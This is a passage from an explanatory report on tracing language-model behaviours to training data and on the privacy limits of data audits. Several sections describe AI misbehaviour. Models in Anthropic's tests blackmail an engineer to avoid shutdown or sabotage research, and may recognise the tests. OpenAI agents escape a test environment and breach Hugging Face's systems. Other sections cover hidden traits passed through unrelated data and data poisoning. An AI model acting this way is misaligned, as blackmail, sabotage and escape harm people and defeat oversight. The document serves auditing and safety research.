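Anthropic then gave the auditor a new tool that turns a model's activations into readable text. It uses two more copies of the model. One writes a description of the activations, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. With this tool and no training data, the auditor succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts, a clear improvement, though it still failed in most of them.

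The game probably overstates how much the data would help with a real fault. Anthropic had put records in the training set to create the hidden motivation, so investigators had relevant records to find. Anthropic notes that, in practice, the responsible records might be extremely rare, or no specific records might be responsible.

The same tool led Anthropic's staff to faulty training records for a commercial model. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues examined five of these conversations, each involving a different language, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). In one, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka,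 but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced the word with "champagne".

This clue led the team to malformed training records that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language. A model trained on such records would learn to sometimes answer English prompts in another language. The explanation is convincing because the fault closely matches the behaviour, but only retraining without these records would show how much of the behaviour they caused.

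The descriptions need checking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they sometimes include false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text, although the general theme is usually right. The tool is also expensive to run, so Anthropic considers it impractical for monitoring a model throughout training. In this case, the team could check the tool's suggestion against actual records because it had access to the training data.

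### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI traced its chatbots' mentions of goblins to a reward rule, and its investigation shows why staff needed more than training records. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

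The habit of mentioning goblins grew with GPT-5.4, and staff found that it was concentrated among users of the "Nerdy" personality. These users received about 78 times as many mentions of goblins per response as everyone else. If the model had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions should have been spread more evenly across users.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then helped staff compare rollouts, which exposed the Nerdy reward. Because the compared answers were to the same task, the task cannot explain their different scores, but the scores could reflect other features that the goblin answers may have shared, such as a more playful tone. OpenAI does not report deleting the creature words from an answer and scoring it again, which would have tested directly whether the words themselves raised the score.

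The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but staff found that goblin mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. Besides goblins and gremlins, staff identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as words the model overused. They found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

According to OpenAI, the reward started the habit, and reusing rollouts as example answers helped spread it. Deleting only those answers would have left the reward in place to produce more.

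It is uncertain how much the records contributed. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4. The reused answers could explain this, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff identified the reward, so the reward itself may also have contributed. OpenAI has since removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Because it did both, a later model without the habit would not show which change mattered more.

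OpenAI's staff did this work themselves, and outsiders could not repeat it without the rollouts and the rewards. OpenAI gave outsiders much less access in a more serious case, after its agents escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

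### Blackmail in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic has tested how AI models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas. In the best-known scenario, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds compromising information about that engineer. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the engineer. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 had the highest blackmail rate of the company's own models, at 96%.

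Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, a more technical account from the same company, considered three explanations:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was accidentally encouraging the behaviour.
2. Other parts of Claude's training, such as training for skills, had this as a side effect.
3. The behaviour came from pretraining, and safety training had not covered situations of this kind.

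They now think the third is largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, whereas in the blackmail scenario the model acts on its own and uses tools. They argue that when its safety training does not cover a situation, Claude treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaves like the AI characters in its pretraining text.

In one test, Anthropic repeated post-training on a smaller scale, using a smaller Claude model and focusing on safety data. The rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly before levelling off. If the safety training had been teaching the model to blackmail, the rate should have risen. Kutasov and colleagues found that models generally became better behaved in further reinforcement learning runs, and they take this as evidence against the second explanation too. But they chose training tasks aimed at harmlessness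 for those runs, so the results show that safety training did not cause the blackmail but provide much less evidence about training for skills like coding and maths.

Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a scenario where the model can sabotage cancer research, replacing the name Claude with a randomly chosen one. The model misbehaved much more often under the other names, although it still did so fairly often as Claude. This suggests that safety training had tied good behaviour to the character called Claude, and that the model had also learned other ways an AI might behave. The experiment does not show where the model learned them.

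The team also tried to change those ideas by adding text. They generated stories in which AI characters behave well, none of them about blackmail, and trained a model on 14 million tokens of them before a round of ordinary chat training. It misbehaved significantly less often than a model trained without the stories. A larger collection, which also included documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Both Claude models used in the experiments had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it.

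These experiments are good evidence that stories about AI can change how a model behaves. They are weaker evidence that stories caused the blackmail, because training on very different text also reduced misbehaviour. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Misbehaviour across three test scenarios fell from 22% to about 1%, but this does not show that a shortage of such advice in the pretraining data caused the misbehaviour.

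Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction. Anthropic was less guarded in a post on X, saying it believed the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

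Neither of Anthropic's two accounts identifies a specific story, website or other pretraining record, so the evidence points only to a genre of writing. The team added stories after pretraining but did not pretrain again without the suspected ones. A direct test would compare two models given the same post-training, one pretrained on the full data and the other on the same data without stories of hostile or self-preserving AI. This would be very expensive at Claude's scale. It would also require deciding which texts to remove, since news reports, film reviews and essays on AI safety describe the same behaviour.

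Anthropic reports that its models have scored perfectly on this blackmail test since Claude Haiku 4.5, but that does not settle the question either, because the company changed several parts of their training at once. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also trained on scenarios very similar to the test. The team says this reduced blackmail but did not make the models equally reliable in other situations. Newer models may also recognise the test. In one case where Claude chose not to blackmail, Anthropic's activation-reading tool produced the description "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although Claude had not mentioned any such suspicion.

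## Behaviours that individual records do not explain

Xiao and Aranguri reduced OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests by removing 8% of its preference pairs, because those pairs visibly rewarded compliance. Some behaviours can't be traced to a group of records like this. Many records across a dataset may each contribute a little, the cause may not be visible in the text, or it may lie in rollouts that current methods can't tell apart. An auditor with every record and enough computing power to score them all could then still fail to find the ones responsible.

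### Sycophancy in Olmo 3

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examines one form, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then changes its answer because the user objects. The researchers asked the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 chat model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer, and followed each with 11 different objections, such as "Are you sure?" The model gave in 12% of the time after learning from example answers, and 32% of the time after preference training. Reinforcement learning then left the rate roughly unchanged.

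The cause therefore lay in the preference stage, but the researchers could not find it by reading the pairs. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs contained a conversation with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, and none of those showed the model giving in. According to a language model's ratings, about 6% of both the preferred and the rejected answers agreed with the user. When exactly one answer in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was the preferred one only 10.6% of the time, so the data appeared to discourage sycophancy.

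Scoring the pairs did not help either. Blank and colleagues applied the activation-based method that had cut OLMo 2's lapse by 63%, but removing as many as 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs did not reduce sycophancy. They also tried logit-linear selection, which scores a pair by how much an instruction to be sycophantic strengthens a model's preference for the preferred answer over the rejected one. Training on the 25,000 top-scoring pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 percentage points compared with training on 25,000 random pairs. With the settings used for Olmo 3 itself, there was no difference.

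Both methods may have failed because they picked the wrong pairs, or because no pairs matter much more than the rest. Other evidence favours the second explanation. Training on 75,000 random pairs from one half of the data was enough to produce the full effect, so Blank and colleagues conclude that a developer could discard over 70% of the dataset without changing the behaviour. Removing 60,000 pairs leaves about 200,000, far more than the model needs to learn the behaviour. But Blank and colleagues did not test gradient methods such as EK-FAC, and a better method might still find pairs that matter more than the rest.

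The choice of models that wrote the answers did matter. In half of the data, a strong model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every preferred answer and a weak one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. The strong model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the weak one. Training on this half alone made Olmo 3 more sycophantic than training on all the data did. In most of the rest, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those written by 23 models, and training on those pairs alone produced less than half of the increase.

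To test the explanation, the researchers generated new answers to the same prompts with nine models and trained 15 versions of Olmo 3 on different pairings. They compared each version's sycophancy with

ln(*s*₁ / *s*₂)

where *s*₁ is how often the model behind the preferred answers gives in, *s*₂ is the same rate for the model behind the rejected answers, and ln is the natural logarithm. The value is zero when the two models are equally sycophantic. It accounted for about three-quarters of the variation between the trained models. The clearest result came from switching the labels in the Qwen half, so that the weak model's answers became the preferred ones. Sycophancy fell from 35% to 0.6%, well below its level before preference training.

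The logarithm comes from the training method, direct preference optimisation, which treats each answer as having a reward that depends on how much more likely the model should become to write it. If one model wrote all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best fits the labels is how much more likely the first model is than the second to write a given answer. Training therefore moves the student towards anything the first model does more often than the second, even in situations that no pair covers. Six other preference methods had at least as strong an effect. Imitating only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase.

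In a case like this, each pair's leave-one-out influence would be close to zero, although the pairs together caused the behaviour. A retraining test still works if it changes the whole group, as switching the labels did. Blank and colleagues studied only models with 7 or 8 billion weights from two open families, and measured sycophancy in only one way. Larger models may behave differently.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

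Anyone reading the Olmo 3 pairs would at least see conversations that might plausibly affect how a model treats users. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, removes even that clue. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model, called the teacher, an instruction that it loves cats. They put this in its system prompt, which the model reads before every conversation.
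2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They train a copy of the original model, called the student, on about 10,000 of these replies. The student never sees the instruction.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it names cats much more often than before.

The records can also be computer code, written reasoning or ordinary prose. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues produced the effect with lists of colours, names and minerals, and with summaries of news stories (*Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, 2026). Students trained on summaries from a teacher with a preference for whales named whales almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all. Other researchers have passed on harmful behaviour in the same way.

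*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct account of how this works. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, known as a steering vector. This shift makes the teacher talk about cats and, through quirks of its weights unrelated to cats, slightly changes which numbers it writes. The student starts with the same weights, and so has the same quirks. Training it to write the altered numbers shifts its activations in the same direction, which gives it the same preference for cats.

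The researchers tested this by cancelling the shift inside the teacher while it wrote its numbers, with the instruction still in place. Students trained on those numbers barely acquired the trait. When the researchers added the shift without any instruction, students did acquire the trait from the numbers. Across 16 animals, the preferences that transferred were generally those for which adding the shift to an untrained model changed its stated favourite. This also explains why the effect is strongest between copies of one model, since other models have different quirks.

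Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found further evidence that the signal has no meaning a person could read. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Noise should have weakened the effect if the numbers carried associations, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Numbers from a teacher that loves lions may therefore not resemble those from a teacher that loves tigers.

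The two teams disagree about part of the mechanism. Hadley and Gultepe found that students copied a steering vector only if researchers had put it into the teacher directly, not if the teacher had received a written instruction. The two sets of results may be compatible, because Hadley and Gultepe built their vectors from requests to describe animals, whereas Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the instruction itself caused.

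### The objection that the effect depends on the training method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is a fragile product of one training technique. LoRA adapts a model by freezing its original weights and training a small add-on to each table of weights. A setting called the rank fixes the add-on's size. An untrained Qwen model named wolves as its favourite animal 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it did so 50% of the time at rank 32 but only 10% at rank 512, and the effect disappeared when the team trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained under Qwen's standard prompt named wolves 50% of the time with that prompt and 13% without it.

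Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models. If transfer needs a particular add-on and prompt, it would matter much less to an auditor of a commercial model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since weakened this objection. They passed on a preference while training all the weights of a model, using the simplest optimiser, which Blank and colleagues had found not to work. They also got transfer between models that did not share starting weights, training data or design. They trained many students with different settings and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student, whose numbers came from a teacher without the trait:

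| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Typical gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

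Transfer between different models occurs but is usually weak. The models in the experiment were also tiny by commercial standards, so it does not show that training all the weights of a large chatbot would have the same effect. However, Nief and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is strong and consistent in models adapted through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. OpenAI does not disclose the service's method.

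Data can also carry a trait that a student trained on them does not pick up. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found almost no effect in Llama models under the usual procedure. The same data did pass on the preference when they added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the table that converts tokens into numbers.

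Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, an increasingly common method in post-training. The student writes the text, and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each next token, which the student learns to match. Preferences transferred more consistently this way and with less training. According to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026), most demonstrations rely on tens of thousands of examples. Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts from a few hundred, each reused several times. An auditor who read those texts would see web pages that the student had continued in its own words. The teacher's influence is in the probabilities, which a log of the text would not include.

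### Detecting a trait that nobody can read

Suppose the Norvane supplier had not written praise for the kettles, but had told a chatbot to love Norvane and sold number puzzles written by the chatbot as training data. Full search would not have caught the supplier, because none of the records would mention the brand. Sampling would not help because every puzzle would look harmless, and text matching would not help because the puzzles would share no words with the model's recommendations. The methods that work combine the records with a model's weights.

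Hu and colleagues search for the instruction that the teacher received. Suppose the teacher wrote the data under an instruction *s*₀, and the auditor measures how badly the original model predicts the data under some other instruction *s*. On average,

loss(*s*) = *H* + *D*(*s*₀, *s*)

*H* is the loss that remains even with the right instruction, because the teacher's word choice is partly random. *D* measures how far the model's answers under *s* differ from those under *s*₀. It is never negative and is zero only when the answers match, so the teacher's own instruction gives the lowest loss. Trying every possible instruction is impossible, so the method, called SALVE, first adjusts a block of numbers that takes the place of the system prompt until the model predicts the data well. It then prompts the model to describe this block in words, builds the description sentence by sentence, and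 keeps the sentences that predict the data best.

In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered instruction named the right animal. One included the phrase "a profound love for cats". A language model that saw examples of the data and proposed instructions over many rounds failed in all 20 runs, ending with descriptions such as a solver of number puzzles. When Hu and colleagues mixed the data with unrelated numbers, SALVE found the trait whenever the mixture still changed the student. SALVE also worked on real preference pairs that they had chosen with logit-linear selection to make a model sycophantic or malicious. Someone can therefore hide a trait by choosing genuine records as well as by writing new ones.

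SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a written instruction, and the text it recovers sometimes contains invented details. Hu and colleagues tested it only on datasets built to carry a hidden trait, not on the messier mixtures that developers use. SALVE can also find a trait in data that did not change the student, so a positive result shows only a possible cause.

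Hadley and Gultepe found a simpler signal for teachers with a steering vector. Before any student was trained, the original model's average gradient on the data pointed partly along that vector. They found no such signal in the model's activations on the same data.

Egan and colleagues developed a method for finding a hidden trait using only changes in weights. They train the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare the resulting changes. Skills such as arithmetic or summarising differ from dataset to dataset, but the hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. The method therefore looks for the direction with a large average change and little variation. Removing this direction from a student returned the animal preference to its original level without harming task performance. Greatly exaggerating it made the model mention the animal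 when asked about unrelated subjects, which would let an auditor identify the trait. The method needs several datasets from the same teacher, and the team tested it on one model with one size of LoRA add-on. They did not test traits that appear only after a trigger, which are the ones an attacker is most likely to plant.

No single check covers every case. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained students to match a teacher's probabilities after removing one company or product name from the calculation. The students' probability of producing the name still rose to 40% on average, about 2,500 times its starting value, because words close to it in the model's vocabulary carried the preference. A scan for unusually likely words can catch this after training. Madl then passed on sycophancy in a similar way, and the students acquired about 63%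 of the teacher's tendency. Four kinds of audit missed it in two model families. Madl concludes that a clean result from the wrong check gives false assurance, and that the remaining safeguard for such traits is to control the teacher and how the developer uses it.

Even when an auditor detects a transferred trait, it may differ slightly from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on data from teacher models that favoured particular colours, animals or cities, then measured how much the probability of each possible answer increased. In 75% of 900 cases, the largest increase was for an answer other than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could produce a student whose preference for green grew most. An auditor who noticed the new preference for green and tested the possible teachers only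 for that preference might clear the one responsible.

### Tracing behaviour through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a further problem, because it has no fixed dataset. To test whether attribution still works, Nautiyal planted a behaviour with a known cause in a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with the made-up word "QZXBT". Ten example answers introduced the association. During the first 200 of 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a random half of the rollouts received a large bonus if they contained QZXBT. A correct attribution method should identify the rollouts that received the bonus.

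In an earlier, closely matched experiment, Nautiyal retrained without these rollouts, and the behaviour fell by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of random rollouts made no difference.

About 40% of the rollouts picked by the attribution methods, which included a gradient comparison and versions of TRAK and TracIn, had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking rollouts by gradient size alone, which ignores the behaviour, scored 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and matched or beat the best targeted method in two of the three runs.

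The reason is that this kind of reinforcement learning compares the rewards of four answers the model writes to each prompt. If all four rewards are the same, the gradient is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. The bonus made the rewards differ, which produced large gradients. The methods had found the steps in which the model was learning something, but within those steps, every method did about as well as guessing at identifying the rollouts that had taught it QZXBT.

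Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout, using new answers from a saved checkpoint. The scores below give the chance that a method ranks an answer containing QZXBT above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. They are corrected for the probability the model assigned to each answer. Most answers from this checkpoint contained QZXBT, so those without it were unusual. Without the correction, no gradient method did better than ranking answers by probability alone.

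| Training run | Direction of the gradient | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

Direction should identify the behaviour, but it did no better than guessing in the first run and worse than size in the third. In the second run it seemed to work, until a fresh set of answers from the same checkpoint lowered its score to 0.53. An auditor who did the analysis only once could have concluded either that direction works or that it doesn't.

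One result was consistent across the three runs. The gradient Nautiyal calculated for the QZXBT tokens alone pointed in a similar direction to the behaviour's gradient, with cosine similarities of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. The behaviour takes up only a few tokens in a long answer, and the rest of the answer masks its gradient, so scoring short passages instead of whole rollouts may work better. The similarity appeared only when the behaviour's gradient came from places where the model had written QZXBT itself. When the word was artificially placed at the start of a reply, the similarity was close to zero or negative.

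The experiment covers one small model, three runs and one reinforcement learning algorithm, so it doesn't rule out better results in other settings. A made-up word is also unusually easy to trace, because a text search would find nearly all the responsible rollouts without any attribution. Sycophancy has no such marker, and Nautiyal leaves open whether the token-level signal would also appear for sycophancy.

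Other researchers are more hopeful. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes a way to improve reinforcement learning by using approximate attribution to filter out rollouts before the model learns from them. This suggests that attribution scores contain useful information, but a filter can improve training on average without showing which rollouts taught a particular habit. Quirke and colleagues report that their software has traced emergent misalignment to training data, but the formula it borrows from reinforcement learning only describes the behaviour and does not trace it back through rollouts.

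### Keeping the rollouts

The logs in Nautiyal's experiment contained only hashes, which let someone who already has a text check whether it was the one used in training. New answers from a checkpoint are a poor substitute for the missing text, as the changed verdict in the second run shows.

Storage is a weak reason to keep only hashes. If Olmo 3 had attempted each of its 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts ten times, with 10,000 tokens per answer, the text would take up about 21 gigabytes at two bytes per token. A commercial developer might produce thousands of times as much, but that would still be only tens of terabytes. A useful log would also record each answer's reward, the training step and the version of the scoring program. For on-policy distillation, it should identify the teacher so that an auditor with access to its weights can recalculate the missing probabilities.

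Rollouts can include user chats as prompts, so developers may also have privacy reasons to delete the text. An auditor who asks for the log after the behaviour appears may find that it has already been deleted.

### Evidence beyond the records

When individual records don't explain a behaviour, an auditor can examine the training stages, the models that generated the data and the program that set the rewards.

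Checkpoints are the easiest starting point, because running the same test on each one takes far less computing than scoring records. In the sycophancy study, testing three checkpoints was enough to trace the cause to preference training. Blank and colleagues then trained separately on each part of the preference data, which narrowed the search to pairs from two known models. A developer can't take the first step if it kept only the final weights, or the second if it mixed its sources without labels.

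Testing the model that generated the data is useful but can mislead. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models to favour an animal, using documents that expressed the preference. When the statements of preference came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about equally biased but passed much less of the bias to their students. Because teachers with the same test score can affect students differently, an auditor may need the teacher's own training records too. The developer should also keep any system prompt it used, since in the standard experiment the teacher is an unmodified model with no unusual preference until it receives that prompt.

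Access to the reward code allows the most direct test of whether the reward favours Norvane. An auditor could take rollouts in which the chatbot recommends Norvane, replace the brand with a rival's, and run the scoring program on both versions. Consistently higher scores for the Norvane versions would show that the program favours the brand. OpenAI's goblin comparison could not fully establish this kind of preference because it compared different rollouts. If a language model does the scoring, the auditor needs that exact model and its instructions, and should score each version several times because the grades may vary. To learn how much the bias changed the chatbot, the developer would still have to repeat the reinforcement learning with a corrected reward.

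## Privacy limits on statistics and on records

Keeping rollouts and opening datasets makes behaviour easier to trace, but many training records contain details about real people, which anyone with record-level access can read. Aggregate statistics expose far less, although exact totals can still reveal a fact about one person.

### What an audit of CommonPool found

DataComp CommonPool is a public collection of 12.8 billion images with captions, made for training image models. Its makers drew on Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They published a table of links and captions instead of the images, so users download each picture from the website that hosts it. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined a random 0.1% of it, or 12.8 million samples, which they downloaded in April 2025. They worked in three steps:

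1. Software extracted any text that appeared inside the images.
2. Microsoft's Presidio, a program that detects names, card numbers and similar details, flagged suspicious captions and extracted text. Keyword searches flagged more.
3. The researchers looked at flagged samples themselves and counted only those that really contained personal information.

The third step mattered because Presidio often mistook random digits for identity or account numbers. It flagged about 4,100 captions as containing a government ID number, and a developer that published this figure without reading the captions would have misled people.

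The team found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. They give no total for these documents, but they did count other kinds of personal information:

| | Found | Estimate for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés or cover letters matched to a real person | 168 in 12.8 million samples | 136,000 to 200,000 |
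| Images with human faces that the blurring tool had missed completely | 854 in 100,000 samples | 100 million to 119 million |
| Full names linked to a religion, race, ethnicity or sexual orientation | 142 in 12.8 million samples | None given |

These are lower bounds, since the tools miss some personal details and the text analysis focused on English. The résumés were rare, at about one in 76,000 samples. A check of 4,000 items, the number in China's standard, would have had a 5% chance of including one.

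Without access to the records, nobody outside the project could have known that the blurring tool had missed so many faces. The makers' documentation warned only that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset".

But the audit also repeated the harm, because the team had to download people's documents again and read them. Some of the résumés listed disabilities, criminal records or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The researchers confirmed that a résumé belonged to a real person much as someone would try to identify a stranger, by looking for a LinkedIn profile, Facebook page or news article that shared at least three details with it, such as a middle name, a city and a graduation year.

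Hong and colleagues kept the images on a secure server, published totals, and disguised their examples with rewritten captions and false details so that a web search would not lead back to the person. Their university's ethics board had not required these precautions, because it did not consider a study of web data to be research on human subjects. Other users need not be as careful, and people had downloaded the DataComp datasets about 2.2 million times.

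Search tools create the same problem. LAION-5B, an earlier image dataset, had a search tool meant to help people find their own pictures and ask for their removal, but anyone could use it to gather information about someone else. Taking a picture off the web does not fully solve the problem either. In the CommonPool sample, 21.4% of the image links no longer worked, but the captions were still in the dataset.

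### How exact totals can expose one person

Suppose a developer trained a chatbot on its users' conversations and lets an auditor request exact totals. The auditor asks how many users mentioned depression, and the answer is 1,204. The auditor then asks the same question but leaves out women over 80 in one small village, and the answer is 1,203. If only one woman over 80 in that village uses the chatbot, the auditor now knows that she mentioned depression.

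Withholding small totals would not prevent this, because both answers are large. Publishing the same total at two different times can cause the same problem. If one user has her conversations deleted and the total falls from 1,204 to 1,203, anyone who knows about the deletion learns what she wrote about.

### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to each published figure. Its definition compares two datasets that differ by one record. For every possible published result,

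P(result, with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result, without the record)

and the same must hold with the two datasets swapped. P is the probability of the result, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget. The smaller the budget, the less a result can reveal about any one record. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so including a record can make a result at most 10.5% more likely.

The usual way to protect a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values increasingly unlikely. The noise needs a scale of

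*b* = sensitivity ÷ ε

where the sensitivity is the most that one record can change the count. Adding or removing a record changes a count by at most 1, so ε = 0.1 gives *b* = 10. The standard deviation is √2 × *b*, or about 14, and 95% of the time the published figure is within 30 of the true one.

In the depression example, each total would have separate noise, so the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 20, too large for a true difference of 1 to be detected.

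A larger group is still visible despite the noise. If 250 poisoned documents contain a certain phrase, the reported count would usually fall between 220 and 280. If no document contained it, the chance of noise alone producing a count of 250 or more is about one in 140 billion. The 400 planted example answers in the invented Norvane case would be just as easy to detect. With separate counts for each supplier, the auditor could also see which supplier they came from.

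But the auditor has to know which phrase to ask about, as with a text search. The auditor also cannot read the 400 answers, so could not tell from the count whether the answers praise the kettles or complain about them.

Every question also uses up some of the privacy budget, because noise averages out. An auditor who asked for the same count 100 times at ε = 0.1 could average the answers to reduce the noise's standard deviation to 1.4. Those questions would use a total budget of 10, and e^10 is about 22,000, which is hardly any protection. The developer therefore has to limit the number of questions or add more noise to each answer.

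The amount of noise also depends on whether the developer protects single conversations or users. If one user can contribute up to 20 conversations, protecting users raises the sensitivity of a count of conversations to 20 and the standard deviation of the noise to about 283, which would hide a group of 250 conversations. Counting users instead of conversations reduces the noise again, but an attacker who planted 250 conversations through one account would count as one user, and the noise would hide that user.

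### Audits on noisy totals and artificial data

Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025), in *Access Denied*, tested how well audits work when privacy measures have altered the data. They trained one model to predict which people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, and another to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They then audited both models to see whether they treated racial groups differently. They used an audit on complete data to estimate a range for the true disparity, and compared audits on worse data with that range.

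In one set of tests, the auditors received only the number of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, with Laplace noise added. On the full audit sets of 7,750 and about 66,500 people, the results were generally reliable unless ε was below 0.05. With 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5 or higher, because the same amount of noise distorts small counts more.

In other tests, the auditors received synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of the real ones. The synthetic data made every racial disparity look smaller than it was. When the disparity was large, fewer than 1% of the estimates fell within the correct range. Records from one generator, PrivBayes, made the models look equally fair whether the real disparity was large or small.

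Giving auditors less of the real data also caused errors. In more than 10% of random samples of 1,000 people, the parole model looked slightly biased against white people when it was actually biased against Black people. Removing two or three of the less important columns made the insurance audit unreliable.

Both models were much simpler than a chatbot, and the auditors were measuring unequal treatment rather than tracing it to training records. Noisy totals worked well because the auditors knew in advance which numbers they needed, which an auditor looking for an unknown cause does not. Zaccour, Binns and Rocher's *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits* (2025), a summary for general readers, recommends publishing aggregate statistics as a minimum and letting auditors work on real records under secure conditions.

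### Training with differential privacy

A developer can also apply differential privacy to the training itself, so that the finished model reveals little about any one record. At each step, the training program calculates a separate gradient for every record in the batch and shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length. It then sums the gradients, adds noise and updates the weights.

This protects people but also limits attribution, because the definition applies to anything calculated from the finished model, including an auditor's tests. With ε = 0.1, a test that examines only the model and wrongly reports 5% of absent records as present can detect at most 5.5% of the records that were present, barely better than guessing.

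The guarantee also limits leave-one-out influence. Averaged over many training runs, one record can change the rate of a behaviour by at most

(e^ε − 1) ÷ (e^ε + 1)

Under differential privacy with ε = 0.1, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most about 5 percentage points. With ε = 1, the limit is about 46 points, so the guarantee alone does not rule out a strong influence. In practice, gradient clipping most affects records with unusually large gradients, which are often the records that attribution would otherwise pick out.

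The limit is much weaker for groups. Adding *k* records one at a time multiplies the bound by e^ε at each step, which gives the group-privacy bound:

P(result, with all *k* records) ≤ e^(*k*ε) × P(result, without them)

Suppose a model trained without a group of records shows a behaviour in 0.1% of its answers. With ε = 0.1, the bound allows these rates once the developer adds the group:

| Records in the group | e^(*k*ε) | Highest possible rate |
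|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 250 | 72 billion | No useful limit |

An auditor may therefore be able to trace a behaviour to a supplier or a large batch of records, even if no single record has a measurable effect. For the same reason, this guarantee would not rule out an attack with 250 poisoned documents. To ensure that 250 documents could at most double the rate of a behaviour, ε would have to be below 0.003, which would require far more noise. Developers often use a looser version of differential privacy that allows a small probability, δ (delta), of exceeding the limit. For a group of *k* records, this allowance grows to at most *k* × e^((*k*−1)ε) × δ.

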